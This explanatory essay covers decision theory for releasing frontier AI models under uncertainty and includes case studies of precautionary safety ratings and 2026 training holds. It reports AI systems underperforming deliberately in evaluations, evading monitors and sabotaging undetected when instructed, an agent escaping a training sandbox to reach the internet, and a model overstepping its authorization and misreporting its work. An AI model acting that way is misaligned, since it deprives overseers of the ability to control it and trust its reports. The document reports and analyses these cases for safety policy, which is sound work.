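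Probability ranges cause a different problem when evidence arrives over time. Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger at exactly 6 percent and can only release fully or withhold. Release is worth 3.4, so it would release. It then runs a test in which half of harmless models show few faults. Among dangerous models the share could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, because nobody knows whether they would show their faults or hide them.

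Whether the model shows few faults or many, the probability of danger becomes a range from 1.3 to 10.3 percent. At 10.3 percent, the expected value of release is about −1.3, so a developer who compares worst expected values will withhold the model either way. Judged by its preference before the test, the developer would do better not to look at the result.

Philosophers call this widening of a range "dilation". It undermines the result that learning something new has positive expected value, which holds for a single precise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a partial defence that every probability in the wider range follows from sound updating and that the evidence really could point either way. The developer's test is indeed hard to interpret until somebody knows how dangerous models behave in it. A restricted release with the payoffs above would also remove the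 conflict, because the developer would choose it both before and after the test.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so a cautious person may refuse each bet when it is offered. But accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga argued that every decision rule for probability ranges must permit refusing both. After critics pointed out an exception, he acknowledged that one kind of rule forbids this, although that rule has counterintuitive results elsewhere.

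A range of probabilities can also be too wide for testing to narrow. Suppose that harmless systems always pass a test and dangerous ones pass it one time in ten. After a pass, a range of 1 to 30 percent narrows to 0.1 to 4.1 percent, all of it below the 9 percent cut-off for full release when withholding is the only alternative. A range of 0 to 100 percent doesn't change, because it includes certainty in both directions and no test result can change a certainty. Further testing is therefore pointless for a decision maker who insists that the probability of danger could be anything.

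### Whether the probability is ever really missing

Many Bayesians think these rules are unnecessary because a decision maker always has some probability, even if it is hard to state, and choices reveal it. Anyone who accepts the payoffs in the three-option table and still withholds is acting as if the probability of danger were above 64 percent. In their view, it would be more honest to state that probability and defend it. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* rejects the worst-expected-value rule on such grounds and argues that an ordinary Bayesian can behave in the ways the rule's followers want.

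The difficulty is finding the probability of danger. When the evidence supports no probabilities, the philosopher Greg Bognar would treat all outcomes as equally likely. He claims that this gives the same results as Gardiner's rule wherever Gardiner's rule applies. If the two possibilities are "harmless" and "dangerous", each gets 50 percent, and restricted release is the best option, worth 1.5. But if we split "dangerous" into "dangerous through cyberattack" and "dangerous through biology", each of the three possibilities gets a third, and the probability of danger rises to 67 percent. Restricted release is now worth −0.3, so the decision maker withholds the system, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating uncertain decisions as if their odds were known, like those of casino bets.

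Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that it is natural to make choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn at random is red than that it is blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference implies that *r* > *b*. The second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first.

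A probability range can explain the pattern. The chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so the minimum chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue. The minimum is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Someone who picks the bet with the higher minimum in each pair makes both popular choices.

The pattern has appeared in many experiments, though some later ones suggest that it is less common than researchers had thought. Even where people do choose this way, a Bayesian can reply that they choose badly. People may also suspect a trick, because anyone offering a bet on an unknown urn may know what is in it. This suspicion is unjustified if the urn is fair, but it is sensible for a model's safeguards, because attackers look for the weakest point.

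*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this dislike of unknown odds from a tendency to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. Better evidence can satisfy a board that objects to unknown odds, but a board that gives bad outcomes extra weight may still refuse release after learning that the risk is exactly 2 percent.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way to plan without starting from a probability. Analysts test each option against hundreds of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this with "predict-then-act", in which planners first forecast and then choose the best response to the forecast. When forecasts are unreliable, planners who predict first either cannot agree on a forecast or trust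 one that turns out to be wrong.

A small version for the release example varies the probability of danger and whether the restrictions hold. If the restrictions fail, the loss from restricted release is 40 instead of 4. The table gives expected values.

| Probability of danger | Full release | Restricted, no leak | Restricted, leak | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
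| 30% | −23 | 3.7 | −7.1 | 0 |
| 60% | −56 | 0.4 | −21.2 | 0 |

Four probabilities, each with and without a leak, make eight scenarios. An option counts as tolerable if it is within 5 points of the best option in the same scenario. Restricted release is tolerable in six scenarios, withholding in five and full release in three. Restricted release fails in the two scenarios where the restrictions leak and the probability of danger is 30 percent or more. The developer therefore has reason to work on detecting leaks and withdrawing the model quickly. If that cut the loss from 40 to 12, restricted release would be tolerable in all eight.

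A Bayesian will object that counting scenarios gives each one the same weight, which in effect treats them as equally probable. The objection is fair if the planner simply picks the option with the highest count. It is weaker if the planner uses the scenarios to find weaknesses, but the result still depends on which scenarios the planner includes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American emergency planners, who used 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. The resulting list of things the government should be able to do favoured preparing for terrorism over other threats.

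To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues describe scenarios by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and include every combination. They do this for four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. They then rate the abilities governments would need in each scenario and rank these abilities under several decision rules.

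Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If this holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. So far the team has rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as provisional.

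## Treating danger that cannot be ruled out as present

Developers and courts seldom put numbers on their payoffs, so they can't apply most formal decision rules directly. They can still decide by setting a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Given the same inconclusive evidence about a model, a developer that requires proof of danger before restricting it will release it, while one that requires proof of safety before releasing it will restrict it.

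### How the burden settles a doubtful test

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50 percent success rate on some dangerous type of task. It tests a model on 100 such tasks, and the model succeeds on 44. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval of 35 to 54 percent, so the true success rate could be on either side of the threshold. The table shows what the developer would do at various scores if it accepts a result as proof only when the whole interval lies on one side.

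| Tasks solved out of 100 | Restrict only on proof of danger | Release only on proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | Release | Release |
| 41 to 59 | Release | Restrict |
| 60 or more | Restrict | Restrict |

The burden of proof matters only for scores from 41 to 59 percent, a range that would shrink to 47 to 53 percent with 1,000 tasks. But tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, which makes safety harder to prove. If a better harness could add 15 points to the score, only a score of 25 percent or lower on the smaller test would prove that the model is below the threshold.

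The burden of proof works the same way when the probability of danger is known only as a range. If the range is 1 to 30 percent and the cut-off for withholding is 9 percent, a developer that needs proof of danger releases the system because the probability could be as low as 1 percent, while one that needs proof of safety withholds it because the probability could be as high as 30 percent. Γ-maximin also recommends withholding when these are the only two options.

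Companies have written both rules into their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies. Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the policy Anthropic applied in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold or the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. Read literally, these policies would require safeguards after a score of 44 at Anthropic but not at Amazon.

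A precautionary designation puts Anthropic's rule into practice. The developer treats a model as past a capability threshold because tests cannot show that it is below it. The earlier example had a 20 percent chance of capability and a 60 percent chance of harmful use, which made the probability of danger 12 percent. Safeguards that prevented about a quarter of the harm would have brought that below the 9 percent cut-off. If the developer treats the capability as present, the 20 percent becomes 100 percent, the probability of danger rises to 60 percent, and the safeguards have to prevent about 85 percent of the harm.

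The designation therefore raises the standard for safeguards without forbidding release. The original law on imprisonment for public protection also had courts presume that some repeat offenders were dangerous, but that presumption led to detention.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) are packages of safeguards. Until May 2025 the company released all its models under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

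Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied these protections to Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. These comparisons show that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than earlier models, but not whether it had crossed it. Anthropic was still trying to determine that at launch, and it noted that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

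Anthropic had also decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to apply these safeguards to its next leading model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and it expected to improve them through use. But it kept Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under ASL-2.

Because of the designation, Anthropic added a second set of AI models that read requests and answers as they are produced and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. It could exempt customers it had vetted. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the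 threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. The company's policy rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, gives mixed evidence on whether the agent meets that threshold.

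The model scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates on questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. It did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, an outside group, chose ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also failed on virology questions that o3 usually failed.

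OpenAI also had seven experts each use a version without refusals for three to five hours. They thought it would most help graduate students and other researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. Their view counts against the "High" rating, since the threshold is about novices, but they did worry about a persistent, resourceful novice.

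OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been on the cusp of "High", so a series of small gains could take a model into that category. Suppose each release adds 4 points to a score and the test cannot detect a difference smaller than 10. After five releases the score has risen by 20 points, but a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor may never find a reason to act.

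The rating led OpenAI to refuse suspicious prompts and have experts review flagged requests, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI later applied the same rating to GPT-5's reasoning model and, in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex.

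### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, its rating for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) argues from past incidents that a severe attack takes three skills, and it uses one benchmark for each. The model matched its predecessor at exploiting flaws in set challenges and scored 90 percent on a test of consistency, up from 87 percent. It improved most on simulated networks, breaking into 12 of 15, up from 8. A network counted as broken into if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

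No earlier model had reached the pass mark on all three benchmarks. But OpenAI says passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating, partly because the simulated networks have no active defences that might disrupt an attack. OpenAI can therefore conclude that a model is below the threshold if it fails any of the benchmarks, while a model that passes all three could be on either side of it.

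Outside tests did not settle the question either. The security firm Irregular found that the model did better than its predecessor in simulated network attacks, with a success rate of 86 percent compared with 68, but was slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios with realistic constraints. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its knowledge, so low scores were not conclusive.

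The resulting restrictions were fairly light. Any logged-in user could still use the advanced functions by default, but OpenAI monitored conversations, recorded each account's violations and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Frequent users of the riskiest functions had to verify their identity.

OpenAI described the rating to the public in two ways. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high'", while OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. Altman's wording presents the rating as a finding, although the company gave it because it could not rule the danger out. If developers often describe such ratings this way, readers will be unable to tell how many of their models have shown a dangerous capability.

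### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of internal tests. A model reaches this level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

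The suspicion had immediate effects because OpenAI's policy requires full safeguards for a "High" model before release, but for a "Critical" model during development too, even if the company never intends to release it. OpenAI therefore stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the weights. The company resumed each piece of work once it met the controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

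This slowdown overlapped with another, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats the concerns behind them as separate. After two of its other models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Only part of the summer's delay can therefore count as a response to the "Critical" suspicion.

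OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company gathered in the meantime. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws are public, Astra might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text.

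During this second test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is stronger evidence than either score, because Astra is unlikely to have remembered solutions to unreported flaws. In further tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and combined them into working attacks.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. This still took some judgement, because the threshold requires success against many systems and the announcement describes only a few. But OpenAI now had positive evidence of the capability, whereas in August it had acted because it could not rule the capability out. A rule like Amazon's might have allowed it to wait until September before adding any safeguards.

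The rollout began two days later. Some cybersecurity customers received the model first, and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security but would not create attacks. OpenAI limited the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

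Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors might stop long tasks unrelated to security. These false positives affect single requests, and they disrupt much less legitimate work than withholding the whole model would.

### Whether a precaution means much if release follows

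OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning. In the three earlier cases, the developer announced the precaution and released the model on the same day. TechRadar took the sceptical view in its headline, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, which adds that the company "releases it anyway".

Developers reply that a designation determines which safeguards a model needs and does not ban its release. Their policies support this reading. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that it will not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, which allows release once the safeguards are good enough. Meta's policy is closer to a ban because the company commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated.

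A short interval does not prove that the precaution was empty, because developers can do much of the work earlier. Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of effort. But the timing also fits the explanation that developers apply precautionary labels freely once the safeguards are ready and the label has little downside for them. The better test is what a developer does when its safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's delays to Astra are some evidence that it will take precautions even when they set it back, as is its decision to pull the release of GPT-6.1, which Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

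A more serious weakness is that the burden of proof can change between the two halves of the decision. OpenAI required proof of safety when it assessed what Astra could do. It then had to judge whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI itself decides when it is met. In the earlier example, the safeguards had to prevent about 85 percent of the harm. If the evidence were compatible with anything from 70 to 95 percent, the probability of danger after safeguards would be between 3 and 18 percent, and the developer would again have to choose between requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger. If it now required proof of danger, it would lose most of the protection that the designation was meant to provide.

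The evidence for Astra's safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such requests and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time against Astra and almost always against Sol. The improvement is large, but refusals alone are hardly a barrier, and OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring.

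OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, however, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra would do this without being told to, and found it better behaved than Sol in most respects. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the report that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

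Outsiders can check little of this. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* argued in 2025 that OpenAI's security standard for "High" models was vague and that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. OpenAI has since published far more about its safeguards, but readers still have to take most of it on trust.

### Thresholds that can be argued either way

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, criticise company policies for ambiguous methods and a lack of real outside accountability. They point out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty.

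ChatGPT agent's threshold illustrates the complaint about ambiguity, because it depends on whether the model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. A developer could have cited the model's serious mistakes and weak performance on protocols to avoid the rating, or its scores above those of most experts to justify it. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question.

A vague threshold for danger favors whichever side does not carry the burden of proof. Under Amazon's rule, a developer has to act only after tests demonstrate danger, so a vague threshold gives it a reason not to act, since almost any result can be disputed. Anthropic's rule requires the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, and if the results are open to dispute, it has to add safeguards. Vagueness is therefore less harmful under Anthropic's rule, provided that the developer applies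 the rule honestly.

Measurable warning levels can reduce the need for trust. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning level for cyberattack, set below the critical level, and sped up its work on safeguards in response. The pass marks for GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar function. But the developer chooses the tests and can change them. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges in 2025, scores dropped by roughly 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI had good reasons for the change, since some of the old tasks were trivial, but a harder test with the same pass mark delays safeguards. An outside body could guard against this by approving changes to the tests and pass marks together.

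A rating can also be based on a finding from the start. OpenAI determined that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, met the "High" threshold in that field but not the "Critical" one. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological capability, but not the higher CB-2. In findings like these, the claim that a model has reached the lower threshold is stronger because it rests on what the model did, while the claim that it has not reached the higher one rests on what the model failed to do.

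Precautionary designations involve the same difficulty, because a developer that treats a doubtful capability as present still has to rule out the next level. To release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, for example, Anthropic had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4. The European Union's code of practice calls for at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so it depends on there being a next level. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, "Critical" is the highest level, so after Astra the company would have to define a new one.

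## When it pays to wait, and what rivals change

A developer that cannot rule out a danger may add safeguards and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with the original Astra, or it may wait. Waiting leaves users without the model and costs the developer money, so it is worthwhile only if it produces evidence that could change the decision or a fix that makes release safer. Rivals complicate the choice because they may release similar models in the meantime.

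### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why it can be sensible to delay an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a planner should develop a piece of wild land. The planner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. If the planner will know more in future, preserving the land for now has an extra value, which economists call option value, that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

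Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. The earlier payoffs were +10 for releasing a harmless system, −100 for releasing a dangerous one and 0 for withholding. If the chance of danger is 20 percent, releasing now is worth 10 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = −12, so a developer that had to decide today would withhold the system and get 0. But if a test will soon be ready that catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and clears 90 percent of harmless ones, the developer can wait for it and release only what it clears.

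| System | Test result | Chance | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Cleared, released | 72% | +10 | +7.2 |
| Harmless | Caught, withheld | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous | Cleared, released | 2% | −100 | −2 |
| Dangerous | Caught, withheld | 18% | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is therefore worth 5.2 before the cost of delay. All of this value comes from the chance that the result will change the decision, so it depends on how good the test is. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous systems, waiting is worth

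7.2 − 20 × (1 − *s*)

which is above zero only if *s* is more than 64 percent. With a weaker test, the developer should withhold the system even after a pass, so it gains nothing by waiting for the result. The poor capability test in the earlier example, which exposed a dangerous ability only one time in four, is far below this level.

Delay also reduces the benefit of release. If each month takes 1 off the benefit of 10, the developer loses an expected 0.72 a month, because it ends up releasing a harmless system 72 percent of the time. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about seven months.

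Option value can also be a reason to hold back a system that looks fit for release. At a 5 percent chance of danger, releasing now is worth 4.5 and waiting for the 90 percent test is worth 8.05, so the developer should wait if the delay is short. But if the developer could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to cut the loss from 100 to 5, releasing now would be worth 9.25 and waiting only about 8.5, because the benefits lost by blocking harmless systems would outweigh the harm the test prevented.

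A restricted release can also be a close alternative to waiting. With the earlier payoffs for that option (+7 if the system is harmless, −4 if it is dangerous), it is worth 4.8 at a 20 percent chance of danger. Waiting is worth only 0.4 more, and about 17 days of delay cancels that advantage.

Some delays are for repairs rather than tests. A repair that cut the chance of danger from 20 to 10 percent would still leave full release worth −1. A repair is worth waiting for only if it brings the chance below the 9 percent cut-off or reduces the harm. A developer that expects neither evidence nor a repair has no reason to postpone the decision, since it will face the same one later with the same information. A board deciding whether to release a prisoner whose sentence has no end date is in the same position if nothing in prison helps it judge the prisoner.

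### The holds of 2026

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits this account best. The company was training an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, when the agent found a way out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand.

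On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models with tools until it had dealt with the flaw. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, except for the model that had escaped.

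The search gave OpenAI information it would have missed if it had closed the first gap and carried on. The evidence that its defences now hold is weaker. OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but how much that shows depends on how good the searchers were. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

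The second hold came at the end of September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorization, or for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness". Making a model less likely to give up at obstacles helps it finish its work, but may also lead it to do things nobody has allowed. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessors, which may be part of the reason it overstepped.

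Another test would not have helped much, because OpenAI already knew about the fault. The model needed different training, and Jain named no result that would lead to its release. OpenAI moved on to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that produces a new model every few months loses fairly little by dropping one, since users get most of the benefit from the next. A parole board has no such substitute for a prisoner it decides not to release.

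On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. The pretraining delay is meant to tighten security around the weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. No incident prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

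The release pause is to last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, but accounts differ on how much it covers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a hold on new frontier releases in general, while Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes one on some newer models.

Both parts have a stated purpose, but Anthropic alone decides when each purpose has been met. OpenAI could at least check whether a particular gap was closed, whereas there is no obvious test for whether alignment has improved enough. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the plan behind it, so they cannot check that a delay took place. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement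 would carry legal risk.

Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so the training delay addresses a problem that the release pause does not. Business Today reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and stop training new models altogether.

In the earlier example, the harm from a withheld dangerous model was −20. This lowers the value of the plan to train a model, test it and release it only if it passes from 5.2 to 1.6, because the developer ends up with a dangerous model 18 percent of the time. If better security cut the harm from 20 to 5, the plan would be worth 4.3. Delaying training to improve security can therefore be worthwhile even when the delay produces no new evidence about the model.

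Other developers showed less sign of waiting. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier releases in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights could delay publication, but only for its most capable models. The Washington Post, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that even the companies that called for a slower pace kept releasing models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its hold.

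### When any one developer can release

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and held it back for more safety testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

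When several developers have similar models, one release is enough to cause the harm. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41 percent, even though each is careful and none acts out of greed.

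The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, and that member is the most likely to be too optimistic. To bring the group's risk back to 10 percent, each of the five developers would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2 percent.

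A developer can reduce the problem without any agreement by treating other developers' restraint as evidence of danger. Suppose five developers each start from a 20 percent chance that their models are dangerous, and each independently judges correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the models are dangerous or not. One judges its model safe and sees that the other four have judged theirs dangerous. This pattern is 729 times as likely if the models are dangerous as if they are harmless, so that developer should raise its estimate of the chance of danger to over 99 percent and hold back. In practice the evidence is much weaker, since rivals may hold back for commercial reasons and their models differ.

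The group could also decide by majority, with three of the five votes needed for release. With the same error rates, it would wrongly approve a dangerous model less than 1 percent of the time and approve a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate wrongful release, but it would be less attractive because a single mistaken veto could block a harmless model, and this would happen 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues recognised this reverse form of the curse.

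The figure of 41 percent holds only if the five make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same benchmark and it misled them all together, the chance of a release would be 10 percent, but a majority vote would give no protection. Shared tests thus reduce the chance that just one of them is wrong, while making it more likely that they are all wrong together. The curse is also less serious for a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw, than for published weights.

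### The race as a game

The developers in that example all wanted the same thing, but real developers also compete, so one may release a model that it would rather nobody released yet. A simple game shows when this happens. Two developers, A and B, can each release now or wait and test first. If both release or both wait, each earns 5. If only one releases now, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. Each untested release also lowers both developers' payoffs by 2 because of expected damage, such as attacks on their own systems or public anger at the industry. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

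| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| A releases now | 6, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and −2 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both end up with 1, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is even worse for outsiders, whose losses are not in the table.

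Suppose instead that each untested release costs both developers 4.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, −4 | −3, −3 |

Each developer now does best by matching its rival, so it should wait if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to wait. In this second game, often called a stag hunt, developers mainly need to know what their rivals are doing. In the first game, knowing this doesn't help unless the payoffs also change, because each developer would take advantage of a waiting rival by releasing. If the damage rose above 5, each would wait whatever its rival did.

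A developer with a lead can also wait more easily. If its rival is six months behind, it can spend six weeks on tests and still be first. This helps explain why, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei had hoped that such commitments would press competitors to make similar ones. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

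In the first game, the old pledge gives −2 to the developer that keeps it and 6 to a less careful rival, so there is a case for dropping it. But a developer that pauses only when it has a significant lead gives up little by pausing. If every developer adopted this policy, none would ever pause except a leader that was well ahead. Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a developer would seldom have such a lead.

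Anthropic's conduct since then has been less conditional than its policy. In September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators, and every step that would slow development depended on others, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out. The six-week training delay in November did not depend on rivals, and it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, as quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

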